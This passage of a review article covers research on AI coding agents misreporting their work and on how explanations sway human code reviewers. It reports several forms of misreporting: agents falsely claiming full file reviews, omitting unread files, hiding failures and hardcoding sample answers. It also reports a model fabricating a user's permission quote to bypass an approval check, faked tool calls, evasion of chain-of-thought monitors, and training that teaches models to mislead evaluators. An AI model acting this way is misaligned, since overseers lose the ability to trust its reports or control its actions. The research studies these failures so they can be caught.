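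If a run left files untouched, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) reads the agent's report alongside the list of untouched files and classifies the report as an overclaim, an admission or an omission. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 overclaimed. It touched 175 of the 221 files but reported that it had read them all, "not a sample", and it missed a defect in one of the files it never opened. In another check, its report was an honest admission. It touched only 167 files, and it reported reading about 100 in full and searching the rest for particular problems.

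An omission is a report that neither claims full coverage nor discloses the gap. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent never opened 85 of the files.

### What the twelve models reported

Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of them (67.9%). In their reports on those 774 runs, agents falsely claimed full coverage in 409 (52.8%) and did not mention the untouched files in 213 (27.5%). Smyth and colleagues count both kinds of report as misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The other 152 reports admitted that the review was incomplete.

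| Model | Runs with untouched files | Of these: false claim | Of these: silence | Of these: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
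| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

The ranking depends heavily on whether failing to disclose the gap counts against a model. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims, but it disclosed the gap no more often than Fable 5, which made the second-highest number of false claims. The prompt asked for the scope of the review, so a report that doesn't mention 85 unopened files has not properly answered the request. The argument for counting only false claims is that a good reviewer may reasonably search a large project instead of opening every file.

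Across the benchmark, false claims of a full review were about as common among agents that had seen under 10% of the material as among those that had seen almost everything. Sonnet 5, for example, opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

### The one-line test and the AI judge

The benchmark counts a file as read if the agent saw even one line of it, which is a lenient standard. Agents touched every file in 366 runs but read every unique line in only about 220 (19.3% of all runs). In the remaining 146 or so, the agent missed some of the text, but the benchmark cannot count these runs as overclaims, whatever the agent wrote. In one of them, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of the lines, though it did find all three defects. The 67.9% figure therefore underestimates how often agents read less than everything.

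The judge is a weaker point, because deciding whether a sentence claims full coverage takes interpretation. Smyth and colleagues ran it eight times on each of the 774 reports, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or just left out the gap, so the combined 80.4% is more reliable than the split between 52.8% and 27.5%. Repeated runs measure only consistency, so they would not reveal a phrase that the judge misreads the same way every time.

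The judge was also an Anthropic model, so it might have favoured the other Anthropic models it graded. But the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which might have made them unusually hard for Claude models. They also made the tasks large and scattered the evidence, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The percentages therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and would probably be much lower for a three-file bug fix.

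Small changes in wording mattered too. In a follow-up experiment on the same tasks, one group of agents had an extra instruction to do all the work themselves, without subagents. Opus 5's incomplete reviews fell from 61 in 100 to 28, even though it had never used subagents in the main test.

### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that did not mention the gap in their review missed 42.0%.

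Defects went unreported mainly because the agents had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. The results do not show that making a false claim causes an agent to miss defects. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more defects (76.8%) than those that overclaimed, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hardest to spot. Across all incomplete reviews, agents missed 57.5% of defects, almost the same share as the agents that overclaimed.

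The false claim causes harm later, when a team lead relies on it. A lead who learns that 113 proofs are unread can assign someone to read them, but one who believes the agent read everything has no reason to.

Even a model that had read the evidence sometimes misreported it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues' interpretation is that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and written out the standard version instead of checking the one it was given.

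### Handing work to subagents

The follow-up experiment covered six Claude and GPT models and 1,200 runs. Half had to use subagents and half were not allowed to.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| False claims, among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

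Requiring subagents made incomplete reviews much rarer, so misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, with 600 runs in each group. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty, which is right for the incomplete reviews. But a user who only wants to avoid a misleading report would still be better off requiring subagents.

The higher share among the remaining incomplete reviews came from reports that didn't mention the gap, which rose from about 20% to 43%. Perhaps the main agent did not know which files its subagents had skipped. But the reviews that stayed incomplete may also have been unusual, so the two percentages may not be comparable. More capable models within each family were no more likely to disclose a gap.

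### When the work is done but the result is wrong

OverclaimBench tests whether an agent did the work it reported, while other tests check whether it achieved the result it reported. According to Smyth and colleagues, Advani (2026) looked for "false success", where an agent reports that it completed a task but the final state of the test environment contradicts the report. An agent can do everything it reports and still fail such a test, for example by making a correct edit to the wrong customer's record.

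Guo and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that agents would hide the obstacle and report success. These tasks give the agent a clear failure to disclose, but they are artificial, so Smyth and colleagues used tasks that an agent could finish.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents' work and checked their reports on it. The coding agents were asked to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. They could try their work on a few sample cases, and the researchers then tested it on cases they had not seen. Six of 42 final reports on newly built agents claimed completions that the coding agent's own records contradicted, as did three of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted.

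Nine in 61 is far lower than the rate in OverclaimBench, but the products were poor. The newly built agents scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases. Eleven of them had scored at least 90 on the samples, and those averaged 9.9. A builder could accurately report a score above 90 on the sample cases and still hand over something that barely worked. (Each task had only two sample cases, and one builder wrote the answers to both directly into its code.)

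The products also made false reports. Of 33 delivered changes to existing agents, 13 produced agents that reported outcomes their own logs or saved state contradicted. One agent was supposed to produce five categories of output, but in every unseen case it left four empty and declared the run complete.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish some measurements of false reporting in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives rates of false reporting during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. An automatic classifier looked for attempts in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of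 attempts by Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1.

These rates appear to conflict with OverclaimBench. Fable 5 had a rate of 0.20% over its whole training mix, but it falsely claimed a full review in 39% of all its OverclaimBench runs. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definitions and tasks. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and the training tasks vary widely, whereas every OverclaimBench task includes a long list of files that an agent could skip. Anthropic's figures are more useful for comparing its models with each other than for estimating how often a user will receive a false report.

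Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one AI model probed another and a judge model scored the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on "false completion claims", which include claiming to have verified something when it had not. But its scores for important omissions and for failing to disclose lazy behaviour were broadly similar to those of other recent models. Combining these measures into a single honesty score would hide that difference.

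A third measurement is more favourable still. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's June 2026 card, researchers asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 only 4.6%. If those figures are right, Fable 5 almost always discloses a failed test but often fails to disclose that it left a file unread. This may be because a failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, whereas the agent can notice an unread file only by comparing the files it opened with the full list.

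Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover misbehaviour generally, so the change in false reports might have been larger or smaller.

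Both companies now have newer models than the ones in OverclaimBench. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that testers found that the November models communicated more clearly than their predecessors, but clearer reports are not necessarily more accurate.

### Testing a stated reason

Reviewers also rely on agents' reasons. Suppose an agent changes `credit_limit` so that it raises an error, and adds this comment:

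```python
# Raise an error so that staff notice missing customers.
return limits[customer]
```

A reviewer can confirm from the diff that the code raises an error, but not whether the agent chose this for the sake of the staff or because an old test checked for a `KeyError`. A reviewer who knew about the test would ask whether it was still right, while one who believed the comment would probably leave the behaviour alone.

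Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they change something that might influence the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and explains its answer.
2. It answers the same question again, with a hint added that points to a particular option, such as a note that a professor favours C.
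3. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. The researchers check whether the new explanation mentions the hint.

If the hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions the hint in its explanations for 50 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%. Models' answers vary slightly from run to run, so a careful study also estimates how many of the 200 would have changed without the hint.

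Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested a subtler influence by showing models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Suggesting a particular answer in the prompt had a larger effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 36 percentage points. Both models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date.

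Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to choose that answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the task sets they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

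The disclosure rate depends a good deal on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives it something to explain, whereas a correct hint may agree with that working. Any single disclosure rate therefore describes one model with one type of hint, and the 25% figure is not an estimate of how many code comments give the true reason.

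These experiments would be easy to adapt to code. Researchers could give an agent the `credit_limit` request with and without the old test in the project. If the agent raised an error only when the test was present, they could check whether its comment mentioned the test.

### When the reasoning has to be informative

The main reply to these experiments is that a model doesn't need to reason to use a simple hint. It can choose C because of a note about a professor without mentioning the note, so the omission is little evidence about what happens on harder problems. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, therefore used hints that helped only after the model had worked something out. The written reasoning then nearly always revealed that the model was using the hint. Another 2025 paper makes the same point in its title, *When Chain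 of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

An earlier method helps show whether reasoning is necessary in a given case. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the text, whereas a changed answer means it did, at least in part.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and one that omits an influence may still describe other steps correctly. This is a fair objection to treating a disclosure rate as a complete measure of faithfulness, but it helps a reviewer less if the omitted influence decided the answer.

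For coding agents, the reply applies better to the transcript than to the comment. An agent that spends an hour tracing a bug needs its written reasoning to keep track of what it has ruled out, so that reasoning is likely to contain real information. By the time the agent adds a comment to the finished code, it has usually made the decision, and the comment doesn't affect how the code runs. A reviewer who doubts a stated reason should therefore look at the reasoning and commands that came before it.

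This advice may become less reliable as models change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the reply above. It also stresses that these findings come mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

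Some researchers are looking for evidence outside the text a model writes. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words as it writes each piece of its reasoning, then train a classifier to recognise where the translation and the written reasoning differ. The method needs access to the model's internals, which most people reviewing a pull request do not have.

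### Why agents misreport

The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report it accepts as complete, half a point for an honest report of partial work, and nothing for a false report that it catches. If *q* is the chance of catching a false report, a false claim of completion earns 1 − *q* points on average, which is more than the honest report earns whenever *q* is below one half. A grader that reads only the final report may catch very few false claims.

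A second version doesn't require the grader to be fooled. If every training task is easy enough for the agent to finish, an agent that always reports completion is always right, so training never distinguishes learning to finish the work from learning to report that it is finished. The difference appears only when the agent gets a job as tedious as reading 519 files. In the first version the grader needs to check the transcript, while in the second the training needs longer tasks.

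Smyth and colleagues proposed both versions but tested neither. The best evidence for the first comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the problem. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Training models to admit that a task is impossible may not teach them to admit that they stopped a long task early.

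Models often reason about graders. Anthropic found that most of Mythos 5.1's long coding attempts early in reinforcement learning mentioned a grader, even though the prompt had not. The rate stayed roughly constant during training, and Anthropic believes that most of these cases did not involve cheating. An agent that thinks about its score could be more likely to oversell its work, but this evidence doesn't establish that it is. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, comparing reports with transcripts when grading only one of them, and then running both on OverclaimBench.

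*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the information agents omit from their reports is mostly information they still have, not information they have lost track of. The researchers asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. Readers answered 52.0% correctly when they had only the agents' reports and 92.7% when they had the full record.

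Some omission is unavoidable, since a report is meant to be shorter than the record. When Xu and colleagues rewrote the reports at the same length using the full record, readers recovered only about eight percentage points more. But a simple remedy is for the supervisor to ask the agent directly what failed and what it left undone.

Mixing up information is a more plausible explanation for agents' inaccurate reports than forgetting it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The "healthy" status in Yang and colleagues' session logs was the same kind of error, since it belonged to an older version of the service. However, research papers are not work reports, and the finding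 doesn't identify why the errors occurred.

False claims can also come from subagents. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent may then repeat a false statement it did not make. The delegation experiment measured the overall effect of using subagents but did not check whether individual false claims began with a subagent, so it doesn't show how common this is.

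*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in simulated physical surroundings, and some reported success after making no progress. The test could not show whether they had misjudged the situation or had used the report as a default way to end the task.

None of these explanations requires an intention to deceive, and OverclaimBench deliberately does not measure intent. An agent that restates a faulty proof in its correct form has told its user something false, but it may not have detected the error and so had nothing to hide. An innocent explanation is harder to believe when an agent opens one proof and claims to have read 240, although the transcript alone does not show why it made that claim.

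In a few cases the evidence of deception is stronger. Anthropic's monitoring caught Fable 5.1 making up a quotation in which the user gave permission for a deletion, when a check required the user's explicit approval. METR's investigation, cited by Smyth and colleagues, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts from a 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of them. Those agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so a check that relies on the transcript needs a copy that the agent cannot edit.

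## Human reviewers: how explanations change judgement

A false description does the most harm when a reviewer believes it. Researchers can measure how text affects judgement by showing people the same code with different accompanying text. Few have done so, and the closest experiment used single lines of code, not whole pull requests.

### Judging an assertion with a comment beside it

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions that language models had written to check the results of functions. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition while the program runs and raises an error if it is false. Some researchers hope developers will be able to review a few such lines instead of all the code an AI system writes.

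One function in the experiment returns the elements that two lists share. This version condenses the code and renames the variables, with `result` standing for whatever the function returned:

```python
def common(a, b):
    """Return the sorted, unique elements found in both lists."""
    return sorted(set(a) & set(b))

# Assertion A
assert all(v in a and v in b for v in result) and result == sorted(set(result))

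# Assertion B
assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

Assertion A is correct because it never fails when the function works correctly. It is incomplete, though, because it would also pass if the function always returned an empty list. Assertion B is wrong. If `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion collects the 1 from `a` twice, compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`, and fails.

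The error is easy to miss. Assertion B passes on both worked examples in the original docstring, because neither has a repeated element in the first list. Of the participants who judged assertion A, 92% correctly accepted it, but only 10% of those who judged assertion B realised it was wrong.

The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds of comment. Participants judged ten combinations each and were told to assume that the function itself was correct. Overall, they recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones.

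The participants did somewhat better than guessing. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, whereas a coin toss would accept about half of each. How well such review protects a project depends on how common errors are. At these rates, if half of all assertions are wrong, about 41% of the accepted ones will be wrong. If one in ten is wrong, the figure falls to about 7%.

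Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 both when they were right and when they were wrong, so a team could not have used those ratings to decide which approvals to check again. The time they took was slightly more informative. People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers did better.

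### Incomplete comments and false ones

The comments described the assertion, and the researchers varied how closely they matched it. These were the comments for assertion A, in paraphrase:

| Comment | Content | Difference from the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no repeats | None |
| Over-specified | The same, and each element occurs exactly once in both lists | Adds a condition |
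| Under-specified | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted | Leaves out the rule against repeats |
| Incorrect | The result contains all the elements that the lists share | Adds a condition and leaves others out |

Kaufman and colleagues found that comments, even exact ones, gave no significant improvement over having no comment, although they had predicted that comments would help. This was true for both correct and incorrect assertions. Comments also took time to read, with participants spending about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one without a comment.

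An exact comment on an incorrect assertion is like an agent's accurate description of code it wrote after misreading a request. The experiment did not show that people spot such a mistake more easily in English than in code, though it could have missed a small effect.

Participants judged least accurately when comments were under-specified. They were right 54.3% of the time with an under-specified comment and 62.7% of the time with no comment. The odds of a correct judgement with an under-specified comment were 0.58 times the odds with an exact one, which implies that participants were right roughly two-thirds of the time with an exact comment. Yet they rated their confidence higher with an under-specified comment (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99).

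The loss of accuracy is the less certain of these two results, because its p-value is 0.037 and Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for comparing several kinds of comment. A strict correction for comparing three kinds with the exact one would require a p-value below about 0.017. The rise in confidence, with a p-value of 0.005, would remain significant after a similar correction. It is therefore safer to conclude that incomplete comments raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy than that they reduced accuracy.

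Incorrect comments seem to have done less harm than one might expect. They did not help, but Kaufman and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy only for under-specified comments. The paper gives no separate accuracy figure for incorrect comments, only an average response time of about 105 seconds. With roughly 140 judgements for each kind of comment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

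Perhaps a false statement is easier to notice than a missing one. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 responses, the developer read the English first and checked it against the code. A reader who works in this order may catch a false statement, but nothing prompts them to look for a condition the text omits. These sessions used only exact comments, so they can't confirm this explanation.

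### From one assertion to a whole PR

Someone reviewing an agent's PR also compares English with code that a model wrote, then decides whether to accept the code. The biggest difference is that the participants could see everything they had to judge, whereas a PR may change dozens of files, and its description influences which ones the reviewer opens. An omission from the description could therefore matter much more in a PR.

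Other differences favour the PR reviewer, who can often run the program, ask a colleague and draw on years of knowledge of the project. Much of a typical PR is also easier to read than an assertion, which puts a lot of logic into one line. Kaufman and colleagues plausibly expect more complex code to make the problems worse, but they did not test this. The comments also came from old models, mostly GPT-3.5, and current agents write better ones.

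The 49% is therefore not an estimate of how many defective PRs reviewers catch. The results on confidence probably apply more widely, since nothing about a PR would obviously make reviewers better at knowing when they have understood the code. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests why reviewers might misjudge their understanding. Programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves soon get stuck if they have misunderstood it, but a reviewer can approve a change that passes its tests without ever discovering the misunderstanding. This argument draws on general psychology and is not a result about code review, but it fits what Kaufman and colleagues found.

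### Explanations that raise trust

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, studied a task closer to an ordinary review. They used nine real PRs from a public collection of Python algorithms, each with fewer than 55 changed lines. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each PR, and 34 participants then made their own decisions. The participants saw three PRs with only the recommendation, three with a list of reasons averaging 320 words, and three with those reasons plus explanations attached to particular lines.

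| What participants saw | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Decisions that followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations of lines | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Trust rose with the amount of explanation, but only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant after correction. Agreement was highest with the reasons alone, but only the difference from the bare recommendation was significant, so the drop from 89.2% to 77.5% may be due to chance.

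An important limitation is that the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done with the PR, so anyone who followed it was right by the study's standard. The reasons may have raised the score from 67% to 89% by helping people understand the code, or by persuading them to defer to the AI. Including some flawed recommendations would help show which. People should reject more of the flawed advice if the reasons improved their understanding, and accept more of it if the reasons were merely persuasive. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up with both correct and flawed recommendations and three levels of explanation.

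Detailed explanations may give people something to object to. Every response that disagreed with or doubted the AI's reasoning came from the condition with the most explanation. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but noticed that it contradicted the AI's decision to reject the change, so they accepted the change. The study counted this as a mistake because the project had also rejected the change.

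The sample was also small, and fewer than half of the participants described themselves as working developers. A programming error made some combinations of PR and explanation more common than others, so differences between the PRs may have affected the results.

In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers a JavaScript exercise to attempt alone, then showed them a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, and let them revise their answers. Programmers who received comments copied more of the AI's code, regardless of their expertise. However, this experiment also used only correct AI solutions, so copying them was reasonable. Programmers might have copied a wrong solution with equally confident comments just as much, but the experiment did not test this. ChatGPT generated the commented and uncommented versions from separate prompts, so the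 code itself may have differed as well.

### Hints and labels

A reviewer often reads a PR's description before its diff, and earlier research suggests that the order matters. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, asked 256 people to rate how hard a piece of Java code was to understand. Beforehand, they told some participants that a fictitious expert system had rated its difficulty at 3 out of 10, told others that the rating was 8, and gave the rest no rating. Both students and professionals who had seen the 8 rated the code as harder than the other groups did.

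These impressions of difficulty did not test whether people understood the code, but reviewers use such impressions to decide how much time a change deserves. A description that begins "small fix" could shorten a review even if the reviewer would not accept it as proof of anything.

Naming the author of the code is another kind of hint. Rahman and colleagues summarise three experiments on whether people judge code differently when they think a machine wrote it:

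- Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect. More complex code did, leading developers to accept more incorrect revisions.
- Huang and colleagues tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students. The students accepted PRs labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but the machine in question was a repair tool from before language models.
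- Tang and colleagues (not the team that studied complaints in session logs) found that 28 students checked code more carefully in some respects, and did somewhat better, when they knew that a language model had written it.

The evidence on whether a label makes people more careful is mixed, and the largest experiment found no effect on their decisions. None of these experiments varied whether a description of the code was true.

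### When training rewards approval

The experiments described so far changed the text and kept the model fixed. In 2024, researchers tested whether training could make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training then favours outputs like those they rated highly. If the raters overlook a certain kind of error, their ratings don't train the model to avoid it.

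In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write programs. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. They then gave ten students ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and let them write and run tests.

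The trained model's programs were barely more likely to be correct than before training, but the students approved more of them. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students' approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. This wasn't because they put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

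The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with tangled logic and fewer functions. The students therefore relied on their own tests, and the model had learned to write programs that passed such tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

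A second task is closer to reading an agent's explanation. Models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Training rewards came from a model that predicted human ratings. Training raised approval of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of this reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and evaluators found their made-up evidence more convincing.

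When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not further training alone, caused the problem. The percentages are a poor guide to today's agents, because the models were tiny by current standards and the evaluators had only minutes. The experiment is still the clearest demonstration that training on approval can make people worse at spotting a model's errors without anyone intending it. The programming result didn't depend on persuasive text, because the evaluators judged the code itself.

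### What reviewers say they rely on

A survey by Rahman and colleagues found that many reviewers begin with doubts about AI-authored PRs. Of the 239 respondents, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust in the code of human-authored PRs, compared with 15.5% for AI-authored ones. About a quarter trusted the two equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-authored PRs more.

The survey also asked what most often convinced respondents that they had checked a change enough to approve it. The three main answers were:

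| Evidence | Human PRs | AI-authored PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the author, the person who prompted the AI, or the PR description | 15.9% | 8.8% |

The fall in the last row was not significant after correction, but the other two changes were. Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-authored PRs than on human ones, yet less likely to treat passing tests as enough. These findings are compatible, because an agent's tests can help a reviewer explore the code even if they repeat the agent's misunderstanding. More respondents also said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it (20.5% against 11.1%).

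Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-authored PRs were harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests or overconfident descriptions. Some respondents distrusted everything the agent supplied except the code. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

But many reviewers still want descriptions. When asked which two things would be most useful before reviewing an AI-authored PR, 47.7% chose a clear statement of intent and constraints. This was the most popular choice, though 70.3% chose it for human-authored PRs. Over a third wanted a summary of which parts the AI had generated and which a person had edited. Respondents seem to want a description to tell them what a change is for, but expect to find out for themselves whether it works.

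They also reported being stricter about uncertainty in AI-authored PRs. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% would block an AI-authored PR until somebody resolved the question, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. Only 5.5% would approve an AI-authored PR and note the uncertainty.

The researchers emailed reviewers from public projects and advertised on LinkedIn, so the people who replied may care more about code review than most. The questions also placed human and AI-authored PRs side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to report a difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the same 239 responses, so it can't independently confirm these results. It adds that 77.8% of respondents had seen more PRs needing review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. Reviewers under that pressure may review less carefully than they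 would like.

Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which Alami and colleagues interviewed 16 people and ran simulated reviews. Alami and colleagues found that when colleagues review code, responsibility for it shifts from one person to the group, and that using a language model as a reviewer disrupts this. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners on how to review large AI-generated changes, then surveyed 43. Deciding how far to trust the code was a central concern, and the resulting workflow accounts for the risk of each part of a change. By contrast, developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues admitted to shortcuts such as skimming an agent's closing summary.

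The largest collection of opinions, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, comes from a sample of 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads instead of interviews. The researchers used a language model to label the claims in these documents, then built a theory of code review from the labels, largely by hand. According to the theory, polished code makes reviewers read less deeply, and scepticism makes them read more deeply but more slowly. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another described reading every line "like it's a puzzle".

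These are hypotheses to test, because the documents include marketing by companies that sell review tools, some of the text may itself be AI-generated, and the 3,100 documents are not all independent sources. The documents are useful mainly because they describe two reactions to the same polished code. Some reviewers say they distrust AI, others say they approve its work too quickly, and both groups may be describing themselves accurately.

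### Stated habits and measured performance

Reviewers say they rely most on their own reasoning when reviewing AI-authored code. But when Kaufman and colleagues tested programmers' reasoning about single lines of AI-written code, the programmers missed half of the errors and were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The students in the 2024 experiment wrote their own tests, another sensible defence, and still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

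This comparison is weakened by the fact that the two experiments used different people and neither let them work on a project they knew. A maintainer who has spent five years with a program would surely do better than a student with ten minutes. Even so, distrusting an agent's description doesn't by itself make a reviewer good at finding its mistakes. The reviewer may just replace one unreliable source with another, while feeling more responsible for the result.

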